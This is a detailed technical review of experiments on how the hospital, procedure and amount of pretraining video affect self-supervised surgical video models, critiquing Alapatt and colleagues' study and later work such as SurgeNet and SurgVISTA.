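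The study remains the main evidence on this question because no later one appears to have varied the hospital alone, with the procedure and the amount of video held fixed. It is old for this field, however. Alapatt and colleagues posted it in December 2023 and presented it at the medical image computing conference MICCAI in October 2024. It uses a ResNet-50 and MoCo v2, while newer surgical models such as SurgMotion and ZEN use transformers and other objectives.

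### The set-up

Alapatt and colleagues vary only the pretraining video between their surgical initialisations. They start each one from ImageNet weights, pretrain it with MoCo v2 on frames sampled five times a second, and then fine-tune it on labelled video. They took the objective and most of the settings from Ramesh and colleagues, who had found that MoCo v2 slightly outperformed three other methods.

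The final version reports 20 pretraining sets, nine procedures and more than 300 experiments. The seven hospitals are one in Strasbourg, two in Germany, and four in Italy (two in Rome, one each in Milan and Naples). The study also uses the AutoLaparo dataset, which came from a Hong Kong hospital not included in the seven.

Alapatt and colleagues test phase recognition on Cholec80 and AutoLaparo, and assessment of the critical view of safety on Endoscapes. For each of these three tasks, they fine-tune once with all the labelled training videos and then with two much smaller numbers of videos. For the smaller numbers, they draw three random subsets and report the mean and standard deviation.

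The phase scores are F1, averaged over test videos. They come from a ResNet-50 followed by TeCNO, a second network that processes the features of a whole video in order. Because of this second network, ImageNet weights reach 80.3 on Cholec80 here, compared with 71.5 for the single-frame models of Ramesh and colleagues.

### Swapping gallbladder and womb operations

In the first stage, Alapatt and colleagues changed everything at once, including hospital and procedure, to see how much a poor match between pretraining and fine-tuning data can hurt performance. They pretrained one network on Cholec80 (gallbladder removals in Strasbourg) and another on AutoLaparo (hysterectomies in Hong Kong), then fine-tuned each on both datasets.

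| Pretraining | Cholec80, 3 labelled videos | Cholec80, 5 | Cholec80, 40 | AutoLaparo, 3 labelled videos | AutoLaparo, 5 | AutoLaparo, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholec80 | 61.7 ± 4.8 | 66.1 ± 4.2 | 79.6 | 47.7 ± 2.3 | 58.3 ± 2.8 | 61.5 |
| AutoLaparo | 54.4 ± 5.7 | 62.4 ± 6.0 | 80.0 | 59.5 ± 3.9 | 64.4 ± 5.1 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet only | 50.4 ± 3.8 | 62.3 ± 7.4 | 80.3 | 50.8 ± 6.3 | 57.6 ± 5.1 | 70.1 |

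When the pretraining video comes from the same dataset as the labels, the gain over ImageNet with three labelled videos is 11.3 points on Cholec80 and 8.7 on AutoLaparo. With all the labels, the gain disappears, and pretraining ends 0.7 points below ImageNet on Cholec80 and 0.6 above it on AutoLaparo. Alapatt and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies features the network would learn anyway from enough labels.

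Pretraining on mismatched video gives mixed results. AutoLaparo pretraining makes almost no difference on Cholec80 with 40 or five labelled videos, and adds 4.0 points with three. Cholec80 pretraining scores 61.5 on AutoLaparo with all ten labelled videos, against 70.1 for ImageNet. This 8.6-point loss is the largest in the study.

The size of that loss is doubtful. With five labelled videos, the same initialisation is 0.7 points above ImageNet. Oddly, going from five to ten videos raises the ImageNet score by 12.5 points but the Cholec80 score by only 3.2. The 61.5 is a single run, and the AutoLaparo test set has only seven operations, so an unlucky run or one unusual operation could explain much of the gap. The paper also says that mismatched pretraining matches or trails ImageNet except when labels are scarcest, but that exception holds only on Cholec80. On AutoLaparo with three labelled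 videos, the mismatched network is 3.1 points worse than ImageNet.

Like the move from Strasbourg to Brest, this stage can't separate the effect of the hospital from that of the procedure. Dataset size is another confound, since Cholec80 has almost four times as many videos as AutoLaparo.

### One hospital, eight procedures

In the second stage, all the pretraining video comes from one hospital, the Nouvel Hôpital Civil in Strasbourg. Alapatt and colleagues sorted a collection of its recordings by operation and pretrained a separate network on each of eight groups:

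- gallbladder removal
- gastric bypass, and separately robotic gastric bypass
- sleeve gastrectomy, which removes most of the stomach
- Nissen fundoplication, which wraps the top of the stomach around the gullet to treat reflux
- hernia repair
- eventration, a bulge through the abdominal wall
- sigmoidectomy, which removes the last bend of the colon

Each group has 50 videos except gallbladder removal, which has 45 because five of its videos were also in the test sets. The labels and tests cover surgical phases in Cholec80 and critical views in Endoscapes, so gallbladder removal is the matching procedure for both.

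Pretraining on gallbladder video beat pretraining on ImageNet in all six settings. The gains ranged from 1.5 to 8.3 points, according to a figure in the first version of the paper, which Alapatt and colleagues posted in 2023. Pretraining on video of the seven other procedures did markedly worse, in some cases worse than ImageNet.

The figure shows those seven only as a shaded band from the worst to the best, so readers can't tell which operation produced which result. A gastric bypass takes place next to the gallbladder, with the liver often in view, while a sigmoidectomy takes place at the other end of the abdomen. If operations near the gallbladder made up the top of the band, the performance lost to a mismatch would depend on how much anatomy the two operations share. The published range is wide enough to allow this but can't confirm it.

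Equipment can vary between procedures even within one hospital. Surgeons choose different instruments for different operations, and a hospital may use one camera system mostly for one kind of case. Alapatt and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on the number of procedures and of videos per procedure to average them out. But adding hernia videos would not average out the effect of a camera used only for hernia repairs, because that camera would still be used in every hernia video.

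### One procedure, seven hospitals

In the third stage, Alapatt and colleagues kept the procedure fixed and varied the hospital. They made six sets of about 25 gallbladder removal videos each. Four sets come from the Italian hospitals, one per hospital. The fifth is the public part of HeiChole, which has 24 videos from two hospitals in Heidelberg, and the sixth is a subset of Cholec80. The two tasks are the same as in the second stage, so the Cholec80 subset counts as the same-hospital set.

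| | Largest gain over ImageNet, phases | Largest gain over ImageNet, critical view |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg video | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Video from another hospital | 8.8 | 7.2 |

Alapatt and colleagues report that pretraining on each set of surgical videos, regardless of hospital, beat ImageNet pretraining. The Strasbourg set generally did better than sets from other hospitals, though some of those beat it. They conclude that changing the hospital in the pretraining video matters much less than changing the procedure.

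The claim of gains in every setting is slightly too strong, because one of the six same-hospital changes marked in the first version's figure is −0.4. That drop is most likely for phase recognition with all 40 labelled videos, where the first stage also showed no gain.

Comparing hospitals by their largest gains also favors the outside sets, because there are five of them and only one from Strasbourg. Even if the hospital makes no difference, the best of five will tend to beat a single set. The outside sets' lead of 0.9 points on the critical view is therefore weaker evidence of a hospital effect. Strasbourg's lead of 1.9 points on phases is slightly stronger evidence, since its one set beat all five.

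But "same hospital" means different things in the two tasks. For phases, the Strasbourg pretraining videos, the labels and the test videos all come from Cholec80, so they share surgeons, a recording set-up and an editing procedure. For the critical view, the pretraining videos come from Cholec80 but the labels come from Endoscapes, a separate collection from the same city. Pretraining on Strasbourg video gives the best results only for phases, where the dataset also matches. Some of the apparent benefit of staying with one hospital may therefore come from staying with one dataset.

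A comparison with the larger sets in the next stage supports the same conclusion. Pretraining on the 25 videos from Cholec80 raised scores on Cholec80 phases by up to 10.7 points, while pretraining on 200 randomly selected gallbladder videos from the Strasbourg hospital raised them by at most 8.1. This is only weak evidence, because scores with few labels are noisy.

### Why the hospital might matter less

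The augmentations are one plausible reason. MoCo v2 trains the encoder to ignore whatever they change, and the recipe in the supplement includes random changes of brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, which also differ between camera systems. The augmentations therefore imitate some of the differences between hospitals. They don't imitate differences between procedures, such as whether the video shows a colon or a gallbladder, or whether the surgeon uses a clip applier.

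If this is right, the small effect of hospital is partly due to this recipe, and an objective with weaker colour augmentation could be more sensitive to hospital. A masked autoencoder would be an obvious test because it has to reproduce the colour of the hidden patches. The study used only one objective, so it provides no evidence on this.

Alapatt and colleagues also plot ImageNet features of frames from Cholec80 and HeiChole alongside everyday photographs. The photographs form many separate clusters, while the surgical frames from both datasets fall into one mixed cluster. So a network trained only on photographs represents French and German gallbladder operations similarly, at least relative to the differences among everyday photographs. This is a weak test because a flattened plot that covers ImageNet's variety leaves little room for smaller differences, and a classifier trained to tell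 the hospitals apart might still do so easily.

### Sets of 200 to 400 videos

The sets in the second and third stages are small for pretraining. In the fourth stage, Alapatt and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds with sets of up to about 400 videos, about 16 times the size of the third-stage sets. In the comparisons below, all the labels and tests are again from Strasbourg.

| Pretraining video | Phases, 3 labelled videos | Phases, 5 | Phases, 40 | Critical view, 20 labelled videos | Critical view, 40 | Critical view, 120 |
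|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gallbladder, Strasbourg | 62.2 ± 5.1 | 67.4 ± 4.9 | 82.5 | 35.0 ± 7.4 | 45.2 ± 4.7 | 52.2 |
| 200 gallbladder, Strasbourg, and 205, Italy | 61.1 ± 4.5 | 68.4 ± 1.3 | 82.2 | 34.2 ± 6.4 | 46.6 ± 3.5 | 51.4 |
| 200 gallbladder, Strasbourg | 58.5 ± 6.6 | 67.4 ± 2.6 | 81.8 | 35.5 ± 8.0 | 46.0 ± 4.8 | 52.3 |
| 205 gallbladder, Italy | 58.9 ± 5.1 | 64.9 ± 3.2 | 81.9 | 34.8 ± 6.4 | 45.6 ± 5.9 | 51.5 |
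| 45 gallbladder and 375 other, Strasbourg | 58.1 ± 6.3 | 63.9 ± 3.2 | 79.1 | 34.0 ± 6.6 | 44.1 ± 5.4 | 53.3 |
| 375 other, Strasbourg | 55.7 ± 5.7 | 64.7 ± 3.3 | 80.5 | 31.5 ± 2.7 | 41.2 ± 4.5 | 54.5 |
| None (ImageNet only) | 50.4 ± 3.8 | 62.3 ± 7.4 | 80.3 | 33.8 ± 4.1 | 40.5 ± 7.0 | 50.0 |

The top two rows, which compare one hospital with several, never differ by more than 1.4 points, and each is ahead in some settings. This doesn't show that the hospital is unimportant, because half of the multi-hospital set comes from Strasbourg. Even if only Strasbourg video helped, the network would still have had 200 operations of it.

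The two sets of about 200 make a better comparison because they share no hospital. Pretraining on the Strasbourg video scores higher by an average of 0.7 points on phases and 0.6 on the critical view. Compared with ImageNet pretraining, the Strasbourg video adds an average of 4.9 points on phases and 3.2 on the critical view, while the Italian video adds 4.2 and 2.5. Most of the benefit therefore remains after a complete change of hospital. However, the Italian set pools four hospitals, and that variety might make up for some of the mismatch. The single-hospital sets of the third stage don't have this problem, but they are much smaller.

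The 400 Strasbourg gallbladder videos and the 375 Strasbourg videos of other operations come from the same hospital and are nearly equal in number, so comparing them shows the effect of procedure. Pretraining on the other operations lowers phase recognition scores by an average of 3.7 points, more than five times the drop from pretraining on another hospital's videos. On the critical view, the average drop is 1.7 points, but the direction of the difference depends on the number of labelled videos. Gallbladder pretraining is ahead by 4.0 points with 40 labelled videos and by 3.5 with 20. With all 120, the set with no gallbladder operations has the best score in the column, 54.5, compared with 52.2 for the 400 gallbladder videos and 50.0 for ImageNet.

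That result is hard to explain if the procedure matters most. It could be chance, since every score in the column comes from one run. Yet the second-best score, 53.3, came from the other set made up mainly of different operations, so both of these sets beat all four gallbladder-only sets. Separating tubes from fat may look similar enough in other operations to help with the critical view, and a network may need plenty of labels to make use of that similarity, but nobody has tested this.

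Pretraining on the 375 videos of other procedures improved on ImageNet pretraining in five of the six settings, by as much as 5.3 points. A hospital with no recordings of the target operation would probably still do better with these weights than with ImageNet's, though it should check.

Adding videos of other procedures to those of the target procedure made the initialisation worse in at least two settings. In the second stage, pretraining on the 45 Strasbourg gallbladder videos alone beat ImageNet by at least 1.5 points in every setting. With the other 375 videos added, the network scored 1.2 points below ImageNet on phases with 40 labelled videos, and only 0.2 points above it on the critical view with 20. Alapatt and colleagues take such results as a sign that learning features for many procedures at once may need a method designed for it.

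More video of the right kind didn't help much either. Going from 200 to 400 Strasbourg gallbladder operations added 3.7 points on phase recognition with three labelled videos, and changed the other results by between −0.8 and 0.7 points. Alapatt and colleagues suggest that a larger network might make better use of the extra video. Training time may also explain the small gains. The supplement lists 300 passes through the data and about 42 GPU hours for a pretraining run, but 400 videos take 16 times as long to go through as 25. Unless the 42 hours is an average, the larger sets must have had fewer passes.

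Alapatt and colleagues pretrained a final network on a dataset larger than ImageNet. It beat earlier pretrained networks by up to 2.2 points on Cholec80 and 5.1 points on AutoLaparo. They designed it to score well, so it doesn't help separate the effects of hospital and procedure.

### How much of this could be noise

In MICCAI's published reviews, all three reviewers of this study ended at "weak accept", though one had started at "weak reject". Two criticized its lack of technical novelty, which matters little here. The third, whose objections deserve more weight, thought the question was good but doubted that the experiments could support broad conclusions.

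The first of them concerned the study's scope, which was limited to one pretraining method, small datasets and two kinds of task. Another reviewer added that the findings might not carry over to outlining tissue or detecting instruments. Alapatt and colleagues replied that they had chosen 315 experiments as a balance between range and robustness, and that MoCo v2 had performed about as well as other methods in earlier work on several tasks, including outlining and detection. They also said they shared the concern and had toned down their claims. The reply on MoCo v2 does not fully answer the concern, because two methods can reach the same average score and still respond differently to a change of hospital, for the reasons given above about colour.

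The same reviewer thought fine-tuning on a handful of labelled videos was unrealistic. Alapatt and colleagues answered that feasibility studies and early prototypes often have only a handful. This seems fair, but it limits who can use the results, because the largest gains in phase recognition in the first and fourth stages come with three labelled videos. With all 40 labelled videos, no set of gallbladder video in the fourth stage adds more than 2.2 points.

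The reviewer pointed out that the analysis ignores how much performance varies between test videos. Alapatt and colleagues replied that they average F1 over videos to reflect this variation. But averaging only gives each video equal weight. It doesn't measure how much the scores differ between videos, so a reader can't tell from it how much the average would change with a different set of patients.

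Repeated runs can be used to estimate some of the missing uncertainty. Ramesh and colleagues reran one experiment on Cholec80 five times without changing anything, and the phase score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 (0.7 × √2), so rerunning the same code could easily produce a gap of up to 2 points. By this measure, the gaps of up to 1.4 points between the two largest gallbladder sets are indistinguishable from zero. The repeated runs used a frozen encoder, and scores may well vary more with fine-tuning.

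For the smaller label sets, the printed standard deviations give a rough guide. Treating the three subsets as independent samples, the difference between two means has a standard error of:

SE = √[ (s₁² + s₂²) / 3 ]

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cholec80 pretraining and ImageNet, phases, 3 labelled videos | 11.3 | 3.5 |
| AutoLaparo pretraining and ImageNet, hysterectomy phases, 3 labelled videos | 8.7 | 4.3 |
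| 400 gallbladder and 375 other videos, phases, 3 labelled videos | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 200 Strasbourg and 205 Italian videos, phases, 5 labelled videos | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Only the first of these is convincing by itself. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because if every initialisation was fine-tuned on the same three subsets, much of the variation cancels when two rows are compared. Even so, the evidence on procedure consists of many modest differences that mostly go the same way, across seven procedures in the second stage and in five of six settings in the fourth. The evidence on hospital is that an experiment found little difference, and that experiment could easily have missed a difference of 2 points.

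The reviewer's last objection was that the second and fourth stages contradict each other. If the right procedure matters so much, why does a set with no gallbladder video do as well on Cholec80 as one that includes some? Alapatt and colleagues replied that going from no gallbladder video to about 10 per cent is a small change and should have a small effect. They added that sets containing only gallbladder video did better in almost every setting, and that they weren't advising against including other procedures.

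That addresses the comparison the reviewer chose, but not the critical view results at 120 labelled videos, where the order is reversed. It also doesn't address the settings in which pretraining on 45 gallbladder videos alone produced larger gains than pretraining on a larger mixture that included the same 45. A more careful conclusion would be that pretraining on the same procedure helps when labels are scarce, and that its value with plenty of labels depends on the task.

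### Later work on the choice of pretraining video

Later studies have mostly examined the effects of procedure and data variety. *Exploring the Effect of Dataset Diversity in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) compares datasets of roughly equal size, some from a single procedure and one drawn at random from a mixture of more than seven procedures. The datasets also differ in which hospitals supplied them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the hospital. Later results from Jaspers and colleagues and from *Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery* favour mixing procedures, which conflicts somewhat with the fourth stage here.

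The closest later experiment comes from Anastasiou, Caramalau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Pre-training Across Domains for Few-Shot Surgical Skill Assessment*. Their task was to judge from video whether a surgeon stitching during a robotic prostate removal was "proficient" or "expert", using one, two or five labelled videos of each class. They pretrained a VideoMAE network on each of four sources and kept the encoder frozen:

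| Pretraining source | Amount | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled part of the test dataset | 21 videos | Stitching in robotic prostate removal |
| Royal Free Hospital, London | 11 operations, about 3.5 hours | Stitching in robotic kidney surgery |
| SurgToolLoc | About 206 hours | Robotic training exercises on pigs |
| Something-Something-v2 | About 232 hours | People handling everyday objects |

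Anastasiou and colleagues also measured how far each source was from the labelled videos. They passed frames from both through a network trained on ImageNet and computed the earth mover's distance between the two sets of features, the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. The table lists the sources from nearest to farthest.

With a small network to follow the features over time and one labelled video per class, pretraining on kidney video reached 60.2 per cent accuracy and pretraining on prostate video reached 59.5. With five labelled videos per class, pretraining on everyday clips was the most accurate at 74.1 per cent, followed by kidney video at 73.7. When a linear classifier replaced the network, kidney video was best throughout.

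Pretraining on 3.5 hours of closely related surgical video roughly matched pretraining on sources about 60 times larger. Adding the prostate video to the kidney video raised average accuracy by 1.2 points, but adding it to either large source lowered accuracy slightly. This drop looks similar to the dilution in the fourth stage of the Alapatt study.

The distance measure did not fully predict the results, since everyday clips were farther away than pig surgery but usually did slightly better. The experiment was also small, with 33 labelled videos, and accuracies were not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two equal classes. Hospital, procedure and amount of video all change together from one source to the next.

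Still, video of a kidney operation served about as well as video of a prostate removal because both show a robot stitching. This suggests that what the surgeon is doing may matter more than which operation it is. The seven mismatched procedures in the Alapatt study could also be sorted by surgical action if their separate scores were available.

### Labels and tests from the same place

The most important limitation of the Alapatt study, which the reviewers didn't raise, is that the labels and test videos in each experiment come from the same dataset. From the second stage on, this is always a Strasbourg dataset, except in the last network's test on AutoLaparo. The German and Italian hospitals supply only pretraining video, and no fine-tuned model is tested on video from a hospital absent from its labeled training data.

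The study therefore measures how much pretraining helps in Strasbourg, where the labels come from, but not how much performance drops at an external hospital. Two initialisations that score the same in Strasbourg could perform quite differently in Naples. Pretraining on the Italian video might make the drop there smaller without increasing the gain in Strasbourg, because the encoder would already have seen the Naples hospital's cameras and technique. Fine-tuning on Strasbourg labels could just as easily erase that advantage.

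For gallbladder removal in Strasbourg, a hospital that has labelled a few of its own videos can use pretraining video from elsewhere with little loss in performance. Ramesh and colleagues had found much the same in the other direction, where pretraining on Strasbourg video helped when the labelled and test videos were German. Neither study addresses a hospital that has no labels and plans to install a model trained elsewhere.

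Most of the models and data needed for the missing experiment already exist. A researcher could fine-tune each of the six initialisations from the third stage on Endoscapes and test them on the Sichuan gallbladder videos, which are labelled under the same written rules. None of the six pretraining sets includes video from China, so the test hospital would be new to all six models. Repeating the test with some unlabelled Sichuan video added to the pretraining set would show whether pretraining on unlabelled video from a hospital reduces the drop in performance there.

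## Experiments on the amount and mix of pretraining video

In experiments by Alapatt and colleagues, pretraining on 400 gallbladder operations instead of 200 helped little, and adding other procedures sometimes hurt. Groups that pretrain on thousands of videos mostly report that scores rise as the collection grows, even when much of the new video shows unrelated operations. Some of this conflict arises because the larger studies usually increased the amount of video, the number of procedures and the number of hospitals together, so a better score could come from any of them.

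### A private archive from eight hospitals

Hirsch and colleagues published an early large-scale test in 2023. They collected 7,877 laparoscopic videos from eight medical centres in Israel, or 23.3 million frames sampled at one per second. Gallbladder removals made up 35 per cent of the videos, followed by appendix removals (20 per cent) and hernia repairs (12 per cent). They pretrained vision transformers of three sizes with Masked Siamese Networks, either on this archive or on the much smaller Cholec80. They then fine-tuned the models, which they called EndoSSL, to recognise surgical phases from single Cholec80 frames.

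| Network | F1 after pretraining on Cholec80 | F1 after pretraining on the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.0 | 70.7 |
| Medium | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Large | 65.6 | 76.3 |

With Cholec80 alone, the large network barely outscored the small one, and none of the three networks beat a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, which scored 71.5. With the archive, each increase in network size raised the score. Hirsch and colleagues concluded that more data calls for a larger model. That may help explain why Alapatt and colleagues, who used only a ResNet-50, gained so little from their extra videos. It can't be the full explanation, because the small transformer has about as many weights as a ResNet-50 and still gained 5.7 points from the archive.

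The Cholec80 pretraining videos came from the same hospital, procedure and dataset as the test videos, while the archive came from another country. Pretraining on the archive still gave better results at every network size, so a large enough amount of video from elsewhere was more useful than video that matched the test exactly.

The archive still included roughly 2,750 gallbladder removals, 35 per cent of its videos and many times the number in Cholec80. Hirsch and colleagues did not pretrain on those operations alone, so it is unknown whether the other 5,000 videos helped, hurt or made no difference.

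### Single-procedure and mixed video at a similar size

A Dutch group made the first serious attempt to separate the effect of the mix of procedures from that of the amount of video. In 2024, *Exploring the Effect of Dataset Diversity in Self-Supervised Learning* introduced SurgeNet, a pool of 2.6 million frames from more than seven procedures. Jaspers and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2025 with longer pretraining and more test data, and added a larger pool, SurgeNetXL.

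From SurgeNet they took three single-procedure sets:

- 251,000 frames of gallbladder removal
- 377,000 frames of robotic oesophagectomy, which removes the gullet
- 382,000 frames of robotic prostate removal

For comparison, they drew a random tenth of the whole pool, about 264,000 frames of mixed procedures. They pretrained the same network, CAFormer, on each set with DINO, starting from ImageNet weights, and fine-tuned it to outline anatomy and instruments in each of the three operations. CAFormer combines convolutions with transformer attention layers.

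At this size, video of the matching procedure beat the mixed sample on the gallbladder and oesophagus datasets in the 2025 experiments, but not on the prostate dataset. The full pool beat the matching video on all three, with relative gains in median Dice score of 8.1 per cent for the gallbladder, 0.9 per cent for the oesophagus and 8.3 per cent for the prostate. The table gives the Dice scores. Its row for the matching procedure was calculated from the published percentages.

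| Pretraining | Frames | Gallbladder (CholecSeg8k) | Oesophagus | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | None | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gallbladder video | 251,000 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Video of the matching procedure | 251,000 to 382,000 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| SurgeNet | 2.6 million | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SurgeNetXL | 4.7 million | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

In the comparison using the random tenth, video of other procedures replaces relevant video, leaving only about 25,000 gallbladder frames. In the comparison using the full pool, it is added to the relevant video, because SurgeNet contains every frame of the three single-procedure sets. Video of other procedures could well be a poor substitute for video of the relevant procedure but a useful addition to it.

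The random tenth also came from many more videos: more than 1,300, against 130 for the gallbladder set and only 28 for the oesophagus set. Pretraining on relevant video still gave better results on those two operations, even though that video covered far fewer patients. The sets were matched on number of frames but not on patients or hospitals, so an experiment with equal numbers of videos might have shown a larger advantage for relevant video.

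Longer training is a more obvious possible explanation for the full pool's advantage. Every network in the 2025 experiments could go through its data up to 50 times, so the full pool allowed about ten times as many weight updates as the gallbladder set. But more updates would probably not have helped the smaller sets. Scores for the single-procedure sets began to fall after 25 passes, and those for the random tenth of the pool showed no noticeable improvement after five, while the full pool's scores were still improving at 50. Networks seem to exhaust what they can learn from a small collection, which supports the claim that the additional video mattered.

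The scores don't show which property of the additional video mattered. A fair test of variety would compare the full pool with 2.6 million frames of gallbladder removal alone, but Jaspers and colleagues had far fewer frames of that procedure.

Another experiment tested whether pretraining on varied video and then on a single procedure would work better than either alone. The network pretrained on SurgeNet was then pretrained further on the matching procedure. Dice went from 0.710 to 0.709 for the gallbladder, from 0.700 to 0.704 for the oesophagus and from 0.675 to 0.677 for the prostate. SurgeNet pretraining had already covered all the relevant frames many times, so the test is weak evidence for a hospital whose own video is new to the network.

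### The oesophagus and prostate results

The results on the oesophagus dataset are the strongest evidence that the relevance of pretraining video matters. Pretraining on 28 relevant videos raised Dice from 0.62 to about 0.69, and adding the remaining 2.3 million frames of SurgeNet raised it by less than 0.01. Pretraining on gallbladder video alone gave slightly worse results than pretraining on ImageNet.

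All 28 of those videos came from University Medical Center Utrecht, as did at least most of the labelled ones. Of the 27 patients whose labelled frames trained the segmentation model, 22 also appeared in the pretraining video. None of the test patients did, so there was no leakage. But the pretraining video matched the test data in hospital, camera, surgical team and procedure, and any of these could account for the gain.

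The same overlap affects the most striking reduction in labels. A model pretrained on SurgeNet and fine-tuned on labelled frames from six oesophagectomy patients beat an ImageNet model fine-tuned on all 27. This is encouraging for a hospital with its own archive of unlabelled recordings, which could avoid most of the labelling. A hospital that downloads the weights can't count on the same reduction, because the pretraining would include none of its video. On prostate removal, where the pretraining and labelled videos shared no patients, a SurgeNet model fine-tuned on 20 patients beat an ImageNet model fine-tuned on 84. On CholecSeg8k, SurgeNet's advantage was small however many patients were used for fine-tuning.

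The prostate scores are much less stable. Pretraining on prostate video beat ImageNet by 36.8 per cent in 2024 but by 1.5 per cent in 2025. Between the two results, the group replaced a 30-frame test set with a 60-frame one, nearly doubled the labelled training frames and added a second hospital. Pretraining on gallbladder video also scored about 0.02 higher on this dataset than pretraining on prostate video. That difference means little with 60 test frames, but there's no sign here that video of the matching procedure was better than video of another.

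Across all three operations, surgical pretraining helped most with small or rare structures, such as nerves and the thoracic duct, a thin vessel that runs beside the gullet. It made the least difference for instruments and large organs such as the liver. This may be one reason studies disagree about how much pretraining helps, since the benefit depends on which structures the model has to find in each dataset.

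### Two million frames from YouTube

SurgeNetXL adds 2.1 million frames from 3,253 YouTube videos, covering 23 identified procedures. Jaspers and colleagues credit these videos with much of the final model's success because SurgeNetXL beat a network pretrained on the public datasets alone by an average of 7.3 per cent on segmentation.

That comparison changes more than the YouTube video, because the public datasets also leave out the Utrecht oesophagectomies and the prostate operations from a hospital in Amsterdam, both of which closely match the tests. SurgeNet is a better baseline because it already includes these operations. SurgeNetXL scored about 0.01 below it on all three segmentation datasets. The gap is too small to suggest that the YouTube video did harm, but it does suggest that nearly doubling the collection didn't improve results on these tasks.

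The results for phase recognition look more favourable. On AutoLaparo, the hysterectomy dataset, F1 was 0.70 with ImageNet weights, 0.71 with the public datasets and 0.74 with SurgeNetXL. Video of oesophageal and prostate surgery is less likely to explain a gain on hysterectomy, so the gain more plausibly comes from the YouTube video.

On the critical view of safety, SurgeNetXL and a network pretrained on the photographs in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, both had a median mAP of 0.47 on Endoscapes. Gallbladder video alone scored 0.43. On balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive frames and the share of negative frames that a model gets right, SurgeNetXL was 0.02 ahead of ImageNet-21k, and gallbladder video was 0.01 ahead of SurgeNetXL. Neither measure provides much evidence that millions of additional surgical frames help with this task.

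The pretraining runs together took more than 6,500 GPU hours, and few groups have the compute to repeat them with different random seeds. The ranges Jaspers and colleagues report come from five different splits of the labelled data, so they don't include the variation that repeating the pretraining would add.

### Five nested collections

*Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery* follows a single model, SurgVISTA, as its pretraining collection grows. SurgVISTA learns from short clips by masked reconstruction and also learns to match the features of a teacher network. Its developers pretrained it on five collections, each containing all the video in the one before:

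- A has 40 gallbladder removals from Cholec80, or 86,000 frames.
- B adds 27 gallbladder removals from M2CAI16-Workflow.
- C adds 24 gallbladder removals, 25 pituitary operations, 8 prostate removals and 10 hysterectomies.
- D adds 140 gastric bypasses from Strasbourg and Bern.
- E adds 3,376 videos from the web, for a total of 3.55 million frames.

They then fine-tuned each version on labelled video of several operations. The scores below are the frame-level Jaccard index for phase recognition. PmLR50 shows operations that remove part of the liver, and the last two datasets show cataract surgery.

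| Collection | Videos | Cholec80 | Liver | AutoLaparo | CATARACTS | Cataract-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 72.8 | 66.3 | 59.7 | 55.9 | 82.4 |
| B | 67 | 76.6 | 71.5 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 83.0 |
| C | 134 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 63.6 | 60.5 | 84.1 |
| D | 274 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 65.8 | 61.1 | 85.8 |
| E | 3,650 | 78.1 | 83.5 | 66.8 | 63.6 | 87.6 |

The cataract scores rose at every step, although none of the collections includes any identified eye surgery. The liver score rose by 10.1 points from A to D with no liver resections in the pretraining video, and by another 7.1 when the web videos added 75 of them. The term "unrelated" fits the pretraining video well for cataract surgery but only loosely for the liver task, because the video includes gallbladder removals and the gallbladder lies against the liver.

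On Cholec80, by contrast, adding video of 27 more gallbladder operations raised the score by 3.8 points, while adding 140 gastric bypasses did not raise it. The final step multiplied the number of videos by 13, including 375 more gallbladder operations, and raised the score by 0.4 points. Nearly all of the improvement came when gallbladder video was added to a collection that still had little of it.

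Adding more gallbladder video to pretraining did not improve the score on AutoLaparo's hysterectomy videos. Pretraining on Collection C, which added AutoLaparo's own ten training videos without their labels, raised the score by 4.5 points. Adding the bypass and web videos then raised it by a combined 3.2 points.

Factors other than unrelated surgical video could have produced these rising scores, since the amount of video, its variety and the number of hospitals all increased together. The teacher is also a complication, because it is the EndoSSL network that Hirsch and colleagues pretrained on 23.3 million frames from Israel. Even the version of SurgVISTA with 40 videos therefore benefited indirectly from thousands of operations outside its own collection.

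In one set of experiments with collections A to D, SurgVISTA's developers removed the teacher. On Cholec80 with collection A, the teacher made almost no difference, raising accuracy by 0.2 points and lowering the Jaccard index by 0.6. The teacher's benefit grew with the size of the collection. A larger collection gives the student more images on which to imitate the teacher, so part of the rise from A to D probably comes from better imitation. These experiments cover only Cholec80 and AutoLaparo, so they can't show how much the teacher contributed on liver and cataract operations.

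The teacher probably doesn't account for most of the cataract gain, though. EndoSSL itself scored 45.4 when the same study fine-tuned it on CATARACTS, well below the 55.9 of SurgVISTA's smallest version. The study used different fine-tuning procedures for the two models, so the gap is informative only because it is large.

SurgVISTA's starting point may matter more. Most other surgical models start from ImageNet weights, but SurgVISTA started from random ones. Its smallest version had to learn everything about images and motion from 40 operations and the teacher, so almost any additional video might have helped. A VideoMAE network pretrained on clips of everyday human activities scored 60.7 on CATARACTS and 74.8 on the liver dataset, almost the same as SurgVISTA's scores with collection C. Some of the improvement on distant operations could therefore come from having enough video of any kind.

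That does not explain the last step, where adding the web videos put SurgVISTA ahead of VideoMAE by about 3 points on CATARACTS and 9 on the liver dataset. However, this step also added operations relevant to the liver dataset to the pretraining video.

The study's confidence intervals on Cholec80 are about half a point either way, which seems too narrow for a test set of only 35 patients. In the results table for recognising surgical actions on CholecT50, the rows for collections B and C are identical, including the intervals, which looks like a copying error. The remaining tables are consistent enough that neither problem casts doubt on the overall rise.

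The study calls its cataract tests "out-of-domain" because the pretraining video shows no cataract surgery, but fine-tuning used labelled cataract operations from the same datasets as the tests. The results show that pretraining can help with a new procedure once labels exist for it, but they don't measure the drop in performance on external data.

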